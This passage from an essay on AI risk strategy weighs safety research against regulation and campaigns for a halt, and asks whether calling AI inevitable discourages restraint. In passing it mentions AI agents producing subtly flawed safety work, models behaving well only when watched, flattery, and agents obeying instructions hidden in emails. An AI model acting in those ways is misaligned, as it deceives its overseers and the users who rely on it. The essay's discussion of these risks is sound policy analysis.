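Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to problems that are hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that a lot of safety research is like that. AI agents might produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice, even if the agents aren't attempting sabotage. People would then release a dangerous system, wrongly believing it was safe. Such research would raise p in the formula.

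Safety work has also changed what companies do, though nobody can run a controlled experiment on this. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and other developers followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks. But Anthropic later withdrew its promise to pause, and most of the industry's leaders supported pacing only after the Hugging Face break-in.

None of these results measures how many percentage points of catastrophic risk the work removed. If problems like the ten in the study account for a quarter of a 10% risk, and better training removes a quarter of that part, the risk would fall by about 0.6 points. That is worth as much as a 7% rise in AI's benefits if markets would have supplied 90% of that rise anyway. Both quarters are guesses, and a model's score on a deception test may have little to do with whether a much more capable model would deceive people when it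 mattered.

### Does safer AI speed up the race?

Safety research can make AI easier to sell. In 2017 Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, which they saw partly as a way to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used the same approach to make ChatGPT helpful and polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success brought heavy investment into AI.

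Whether such work does more harm than good depends on how much it speeds up AI development and how much the lost time would have reduced the risk. Suppose a project removes one point of risk but brings powerful AI forward by three months. If an extra year of preparation would have removed four points, the three lost months would have removed one, so the project leaves the risk unchanged. If the year would have removed only one point, the project is still well worth doing. By the AI Futures Project's much higher estimate of 35 points for a year, the three lost months would have removed almost nine.

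Someone who thinks that markets drive AI has a partial answer to this objection. If customers badly wanted polite chatbots, some company would soon have found a way to make them without safety researchers' help. In that case the researchers can't have sped up AI much, but they can't have reduced the risk much either, since companies would have made the same safety improvements anyway.

This suggests that safety researchers should prefer work that companies would not pay for. A business will pay to stop its AI from inventing facts or obeying instructions hidden in an email. It has less reason to pay for tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon, or for ways to detect that a model is behaving well only because someone is watching. A company might even lose sales by removing flattery, because some users enjoy it.

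Even safety work that helps sales can be worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can become optimal if rules or other measures prevent misuse. A hospital that can trust an AI system may start saving patients' lives with it sooner. The work does harm when the extra sales pay for a faster race to more dangerous systems, which a company's investors will usually want.

### Research, regulation or a halt

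Advocates can put their effort into technical research, regulation or campaigning for a halt. Technical research needs the least cooperation. A group that finds a cheap way to make models more honest can publish it, and every developer can use it, including those in China. The work remains useful if another company takes the lead. It doesn't help much if companies ignore it or people deliberately misuse AI.

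Regulation can make companies use safeguards that cost them money. If the risk is 10%, a law that cut it to 9% would be worth having even if it permanently reduced AI's benefits by up to 1.1%. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A 1% tax on all the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 would raise over $7 billion, though not all of that spending is on chips.

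Amodei thinks companies should obviously take voluntary measures, but he is more cautious about laws because they can destroy economic value, backfire, and coerce people who may be right to doubt the risks. He therefore wants limited rules until there is evidence to justify stronger ones. But a legislature can take years to pass a law, and the evidence may come only a few months before the danger.

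In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose that a regulator cap how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, and raise the cap faster or slower depending on what people have learned. In their model, the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants, and no other policy does better in the worst case. A company that privately learns of a danger may go slower than the cap, which only helps. They assume that the regulator can measure and enforce the limit, which would be difficult for AI.

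Campaigning for a halt might fail, but it would have a much larger effect if it succeeded. Suppose a halt would reduce a risk from 10% to 5%. A campaign that raised the chance of a halt by one percentage point would then reduce the risk by 0.05 points on average. Research that reliably reduced the risk by half a point would do ten times as much. But if the campaign raised the chance of a halt by ten points, it would reduce the risk as much as the research. Even a campaign that fails to get a halt can make voters more willing to accept milder laws.

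The inevitability claim favours technical research most clearly, because safer methods are useful whoever builds powerful AI. It is also compatible with regulation that controls how companies build AI without trying to prevent it. It counts most heavily against campaigning for a halt, because if nothing can stop AI, the chance of a halt is zero and the campaign can help only indirectly. But the claim doesn't rule out a halt that several governments enforce together.

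Research alone may not be enough, either. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and studying it would take many such runs. They worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capabilities. Similarly, in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, people learn to reduce a technology's harms over time, but this learning can slow once the technology is used on a larger scale. Because safety research may need extra time, someone who thinks that powerful AI is certain to arrive, but not on any fixed date, has good reason to support pacing as well as research.

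## Does calling AI inevitable weaken the case for restraint?

A company is more likely to slow down if it thinks its rivals might do the same. Anyone who calls AI inevitable implies that those rivals won't. Some critics therefore object to the claim because it discourages restraint, whether or not it is accurate.

### Three separate charges

Critics say that the inevitability claim is false, that people make it true by believing it, and that it serves those who profit from AI. They often make these charges together, but each can be true without the others.

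Whether someone has an interest in a forecast doesn't show whether it is true. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain may be right, and a historian with nothing to sell can be wrong about where technology is going. A forecast can also make itself come true, even if the person who made it gains nothing. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. The sociologist Robert Merton, who also studied duplicate discoveries, used this example in 1948 when he introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy".

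A false rumour that a bank is failing can come true within days if it leads depositors to withdraw their money. Even then, the failure was not inevitable, because the bank would have survived if its depositors had stayed calm. Similarly, if companies build powerful AI only because each expects the others to, people who predicted it will have been right, but wrong if they also said that nothing could stop it.

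However, the inevitability claim is only about what people can do alone, and a shared belief in it can make it true. In a bank run, no single depositor can save the bank by staying home, so it makes sense for each to withdraw their money. Similarly, it may be true that nobody can stop powerful AI alone, but people may have created that situation by expecting it, and they may still be able to get out of it together.

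### When a belief makes itself true

Expectations matter only if they change what somebody does. In the earlier game with two companies, if a company values joint restraint more than winning alone, whether it races depends on what it believes its rival will do. If it values winning alone more, it races regardless of what it believes.

With more companies, a small change in expectations can have a large effect. Suppose there are five, and each will hold back if enough of the others do. Company A needs one other to hold back, B and C need two, D needs three, and E needs all four.

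| What every company expects | Who holds back at first | What happens once they see each other's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Two others will hold back | A, B and C | D sees three companies holding back and joins them, and then E does too |
| One other will hold back | A | A sees that it is alone and races |

The companies want the same things in both rows. If a commentator had persuaded each of them to expect one fewer partner in restraint, all five would have raced instead of holding back.

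But if C will race regardless, the others will end up racing too, even if everyone starts out expecting restraint. E stops holding back when it sees C racing, D stops because E has, and B and then A follow. In this case, optimism only delays the race, and it was correct to call the race inevitable. If E is the one that always races, the other four can still hold back, since none of them needed E to do so. So whether talk of inevitability does any damage depends on whether some company is determined to race and how strongly the others react to it. Mark Zuckerberg rejected pacing in September 2026, and Amodei and Altman did not withdraw their support for it in response, though they had sacrificed little for it by then.

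It also matters who is speaking. When the head of a frontier developer says that nobody will slow down, he tells his rivals what his own company is likely to do, which can influence what they do. In January 2026, Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable. When he asked for pacing in September, Altman agreed within hours. The Hugging Face break-in had happened in between, so we can't tell how Altman would have answered in January, but his quick agreement suggests that part of the obstacle was each company waiting for another to go first.

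### Rivals who expect a race

The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that belief in transformative AI encourages people to build it. They call anyone who believes AI will certainly or probably transform society a "transformationalist", whether that person looks forward to the result or dreads it.

Fisher and Severini think certainty is very hard to justify. A transformationalist has to believe that a machine can be intelligent and that we could tell if it was, that long-run past trends are a guide to the future, and that new ideas will keep arriving faster than new obstacles. They say technical knowledge can't settle any of these. Someone who is 90% sure of each and treats them as independent should be only 73% sure that all three are true.

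The record of confident forecasts supports their caution. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams used the growth in coal output to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have done badly too. Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth always levels off, fitted a curve in which internet use levelled off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

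The argument that belief in inevitability leads to racing comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1993 he argued that superintelligence would bring such an advantage that people would do anything to have it first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

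They argue for this but don't measure it, and they don't identify a company or government that sped up because of the belief. Some of the sceptical evidence they cite is also dated. They mention the worry that models would get worse from training on other models' text, but frontier models improved quickly through 2025 and 2026. That progress makes it more reasonable to call powerful AI likely, but it doesn't show that nobody could have stopped it.

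History offers clearer examples of countries racing against rivals they overestimated. In 1939 refugee physicists urged the American government to look into an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one. By 1942 the German army had given up on having a bomb in time for the war, but the Americans only learned this near the end of 1944. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the project on grounds of conscience, but almost everyone else stayed. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that America was ahead. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force.

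In both cases, people went on believing in a race after the evidence no longer supported it. Neither case was simply careless talk, though. The refugees had good reason to be afraid, and it would have been reckless to assume that Germany wasn't trying.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this concern to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether China was racing America to superintelligence and warned that claiming it was could help start such a race.

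By late 2026 Chinese developers had models close to the American frontier. This is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because a company can build good models to sell them, as most American companies do, without its government having decided to race to superintelligence. American policy also gave China strong reasons to want its own AI and to prepare for a race, since China couldn't buy the best chips and heard the American president talk about winning.

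### Legislators who stop considering limits

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studies how American senators first discussed AI, using six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of about three lines each into themes and found three that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, it is inevitable, and America must lead it.

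William Dally of Nvidia, for example, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can send software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of experts' calls for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with hardly anyone there to enforce the law. Leach concludes that Blumenthal ruled out laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it because he saw AI as inevitable.

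The quotations show that senators and witnesses talked about AI in similar ways, but not that the senators got their views from the witnesses. Booker made his remark at the first hearing and Dally made his at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally. Leach also chose the themes and coded the passages alone, gives examples rather than counts, and doesn't compare these senators with others who heard different testimony. Leach infers that Sam Altman believed AI was inevitable because Altman contrasted releasing it gradually with building it in secret and releasing it all at once, and never mentioned the option of not building it.

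Blumenthal's conduct also fits the conclusion poorly. In September 2023 he and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law that would require developers of advanced AI to get a licence. Altman had himself suggested a licensing agency at the first hearing. Congress passed no such law, but Blumenthal evidently thought strict rules were realistic even though a pause was not. His gold-rush comparison can even be taken as an argument for enforcing rules on developers.

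The study is more convincing about what didn't come up. Two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. A senator who wanted to know how a pause might work could have asked them. But if he has already decided that a pause won't happen, he has no reason to ask, and nobody learns whether the obstacles are as large as he thinks.

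Leach borrows an older example of this from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato-harvesting machine that eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farmworkers sued, arguing that the university had spent public money on a machine that benefited a few private businesses. A public university had chosen to pay for the machine, so it was reasonable to ask whether it should have, but many people dismissed the critics as opponents of technology.

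Leach also observes that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable and warned that heavy regulation would stifle it. These claims can't both be true of the same thing. A company could answer that AI is inevitable somewhere in the world and that bad rules would merely drive it out of America. That answer is consistent, but it is about who builds AI, and it depends on other countries refusing to adopt similar rules.

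Any effect that talk of inevitability had in 2023 wasn't permanent. By June 2026, Amodei found policymakers unusually open to action, after a model's hacking skills had frightened them. Legislators who have stopped thinking about limits on AI can evidently start again, though they will have lost years they might have spent working out the details.

### A public that gets used to the idea

Psychologists have tested whether people come to like what they expect to get. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) report one such test in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave 288 people a forecast that they attributed to a group of experts. The versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated, on a nine-point scale, how desirable each man's presidency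 would be.

Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when it seemed more likely. Supporters of both parties also rated their own candidate as less desirable as his chances fell. Democrats rated Bush only slightly higher as his chances rose, which could be due to chance. People who supported neither party didn't change their ratings, which suggests that people adjust their preferences only for outcomes they care about.

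In a second experiment, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that their tuition had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing. The students disliked a large rise less when it was more likely, and found a large cut less attractive when it was less likely. The odds did not affect how they felt about small changes.

If people respond to AI in the same way, those who expect it to change their lives would be the most inclined to accept it. But Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people may resist a change that is likely but not certain. In a study of 76 students, they told one group that the government would definitely lower speed limits in cities, and another that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. A control group learned only that experts thought lower limits would be safer. Compared with the control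 group, students who thought the change was certain liked it more, and those who thought it was merely likely liked it less. Among frequent drivers, the standardised effect was about 0.4 in each direction.

They then asked 258 American adults about a ban on using a phone while driving. People who thought the ban was certain said that using a phone in the car mattered less to them, while those who thought it was very or somewhat likely said it mattered more. Neither reaction appeared when the ban would apply in India.

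| What people believed | What they did |
|---|---|
| A president they didn't want was likelier to win | Republicans warmed to him, Democrats barely did |
| A large tuition rise was likelier | They minded it less |
| A restriction on driving was certain | They accepted it more |
| A restriction on driving was likely but could still fail | They resisted it more |

The two papers report conflicting reactions to outcomes that are probable but not certain. Students got used to a tuition rise that had an 80% chance of happening, while drivers resisted a ban that was very likely. Perhaps people react differently when someone takes away a freedom. If AI feels to them more like a ban than a tuition rise, they might resist it when told it is very likely but give in when told it is inevitable.

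It would be unwise to rely heavily on this. The first driving experiment had only about 25 students in each group, and some of its overall effects were close to what chance might produce. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. The attempt failed, and although it did not test Kay's or Laurin's results, Kay and his colleagues had based their hypothesis partly on dissonance theory.

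Real events show a similar pattern. Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, one of them registered in advance. San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably just after it began than just before. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers recalled smoking less in those places than they had reported earlier. Americans surveyed in the three days after Donald Trump's first inauguration thought better of his presidency than they had beforehand. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this was true even of people who had wanted someone else to win.

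Critics of the inevitability claim could take this as a warning that people will put up with almost anything once it arrives, but the same tendency should help restraint just as much. If a government limited AI development and the law clearly wasn't going away, people who had opposed it would probably mind it less. Laurin concludes more generally that polls taken before a policy starts overestimate how much opposition will remain afterwards. The tendency therefore favours whoever changes the situation first, which at present is AI companies.

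The size of the shift also depends on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court protected them in 1973, but that attitudes moved less after the court legalised same-sex marriage. Other things also changed in those years, so the rulings may not have caused either shift.

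None of these experiments was about AI, and neither Leach nor Fisher and Severini tested how people respond to hearing that AI is inevitable. Researchers could easily test this directly by telling one random group that powerful AI is certain, another that it is likely and a third that it depends on what governments decide, then asking people in each group whether they support limits and would write to a legislator about them. Without such evidence, the idea that calling AI inevitable makes the public passive is a plausible guess based on experiments about elections, tuition fees and traffic laws.

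Polls suggest that Americans, at least, have not come to favor fast AI development. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. In a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its wording may be biased, but Gallup has no such stake. However, both surveys asked people what they want, and people who want AI to slow down but think that nothing can slow it would give the same answers and then do nothing about it. If talk of inevitability weakens support for restraint, it probably does so by discouraging people from acting, which a poll about preferences wouldn't detect.

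### Who gains from saying it

A 1998 essay in MIT Technology Review pointed out that people who prophesy an unstoppable future can earn lecture fees and book contracts, while their audience gets the comfort of thinking that the future is already decided. The essay warned that people who should be deciding how schools and clinics use technology may then see no point in trying.

In *The inevitability fetish*, the blogger jodi7768 argues that technology companies need investors to believe AI is inevitable, because otherwise they couldn't raise the money to build it. Of the ways this belief might be self-fulfilling, this one has the best evidence, since building AI in 2026 depended heavily on what investors expected it to earn later.

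Investors need to believe that AI will be profitable, and powerful AI could be inevitable yet earn its developers very little. A company raising funds therefore has reason to say that AI is coming and that the company will lead. The claim that nobody can stop AI is more useful when the company is talking to legislators, or to employees who have doubts about their work.

One of the post's readers objected that calling AI inevitable is more than a sales pitch. Free models that anyone can run are already available, and a single person created OpenClaw, an AI agent that became hugely popular in early 2026. This is a fair point about existing AI, but it applies much less to a future model that would need 100,000 chips to train.

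jodi7768 makes a more useful point by separating three claims that people run together: you can't stop AI, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build it as fast as you can. Nobody can stop death, and hardly anyone concludes that we should hasten it. Barnett and colleagues do want to hasten automation, but they give a separate reason, which is that they think the result will be good. Someone who moves from "can't" to "should" without such a reason has simply skipped a step.

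Amodei also gains from the inevitability claim, because founding Anthropic is much easier to defend if others would have built powerful AI anyway. This is a reason to check his argument carefully and to see whether people without a stake agree with it. Some do, and even a few of the people who most want to stop AI expect to fail.

### The case for saying it anyway

People who believe that nobody can stop AI should be free to say so. If experts kept quiet about this to keep hope alive, the public would have good reason to stop trusting them, including on the dangers of AI. False hope can also waste time, since an advocate who campaigns for ten years for a halt that was never possible could have spent those years making models safer.

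Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, takes the opposite view in a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025). She thinks that advocates who call a moratorium unrealistic weaken their own position and make a moratorium less realistic, because "what's realistic is to some extent what the public says is realistic". She wants them to ask for a pause immediately, as a negotiator asks for the full price.

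That is sound advice when public opinion can deliver what you are bargaining for, but it is riskier when getting half of what you ask for would be worse than getting nothing. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, replied to Elmore that a pause by America alone would let China catch up. The two countries would then reach the most dangerous stage at about the same time, with less time to spare for safety. He compared it to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. Shulman supports an international agreement, but he wants advocates to consider what effect their campaign will have had if it never achieves one.

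Another commenter, Larks, described three ways an American pause might not have this effect. China might gain a clear enough lead to be careful, it might relax and pause too, or it might slow down because it had been copying American models. Shulman thought the first two unlikely. He accepted that the third was partly true but still expected the gap to close. Their disagreement is about how China would behave, and American campaigners' confidence would not settle it. Elmore's argument is stronger when the obstacle is American opinion than when it is another government.

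Sharpe, who rejects inevitability, didn't call for an immediate pause either. In 2025 he thought a pause was neither feasible nor quite warranted, and suggested agreeing in advance on warning signs that would trigger a coordinated one. The Hugging Face break-in a year later looks like the kind of event he had in mind, but there was no such agreement, so each company worked out its own response.

Expecting AI can also motivate people to prepare. When people hear that a hurricane is coming, they board up their windows, which reduces the damage even though it doesn't affect the storm. Many safety researchers chose their careers because they thought powerful AI was coming. If they had believed that governments would prevent it, they might have chosen other work. The leverage argument relies on this effect.

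The comparison is flawed because people can't influence hurricanes. Climate change is closer to AI, because the same people can both build sea walls and cut emissions, and someone who thinks further warming is certain may build walls and neglect emissions. Forecasters can avoid encouraging this by giving a probability. Calling a 95% likely outcome "inevitable" ignores the other 5%, which may matter a lot. In the earlier example, a halt cut a 10% risk in half, so even a 5% chance of that halt would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk on average. People who had rounded that chance down to zero wouldn't campaign for the halt.

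So someone who says "I think somebody will probably build this, whatever my company does" can reasonably defend the statement as honest. That defence is much weaker for "this can't be stopped", unless the speaker has considered what governments could do together and has reasons to think they would fail.

### Do warnings of doom feed the race too?

People who warn about AI can face the same accusation. Warning that a technology might end civilisation implies that it is extremely powerful, and some listeners will want it for that reason. Fisher and Severini note that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how a superintelligent machine could threaten humanity. They took the warning seriously, but their response added a competitor to the field. A year after the book came out, they helped to found OpenAI, partly because they were worried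 about leaving the technology to Google.

Russell's Senate testimony contained a similar mixture of alarm and temptation. Russell, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, said that artificial general intelligence would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and described this as "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the whole American stock market, and notes that Russell didn't explain the figure at the hearing. Russell probably meant to show how strong the pressure to build it was, but a senator could just as easily have concluded that America should build it first.

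Warnings can also produce restraint. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers, on the risk of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General cited such warnings when he put forward ideas for governing AI internationally. The 2026 letter from AI companies' employees and the pauses that followed also came from alarmed people.

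Which effect is stronger depends on what the listener takes from the warning. In the earlier two-company game, where joint restraint was worth 4 and a safe win 5, restraint could hold if the chance of losing control was above 20%. If a warning convinces a company that the prize is twice as large, a safe win is worth 10, and joint restraint looks better only if the company believes the chance of losing control is above 60%. A warning can therefore make the race worse if it persuades companies that AI is powerful more than it persuades them that AI is hard to control.

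Matthew Barnett, one of the determinists from Mechanize, denies in another comment on Sharpe's post that the companies are trapped in a race they would all like to leave. An AI that killed everyone would also kill its makers and wipe out their shares, so each company already has good reason to weigh the danger. He thinks they move fast because they disagree with their critics about how large the danger is. If so, warnings should mostly slow companies down, and good evidence of danger would do so even without an agreement.

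He understates how much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. His argument also seems inconsistent with the rest of his position. If companies would slow down once convinced of the danger, the pace of AI depends on what a fairly small number of people believe, and their beliefs can change.
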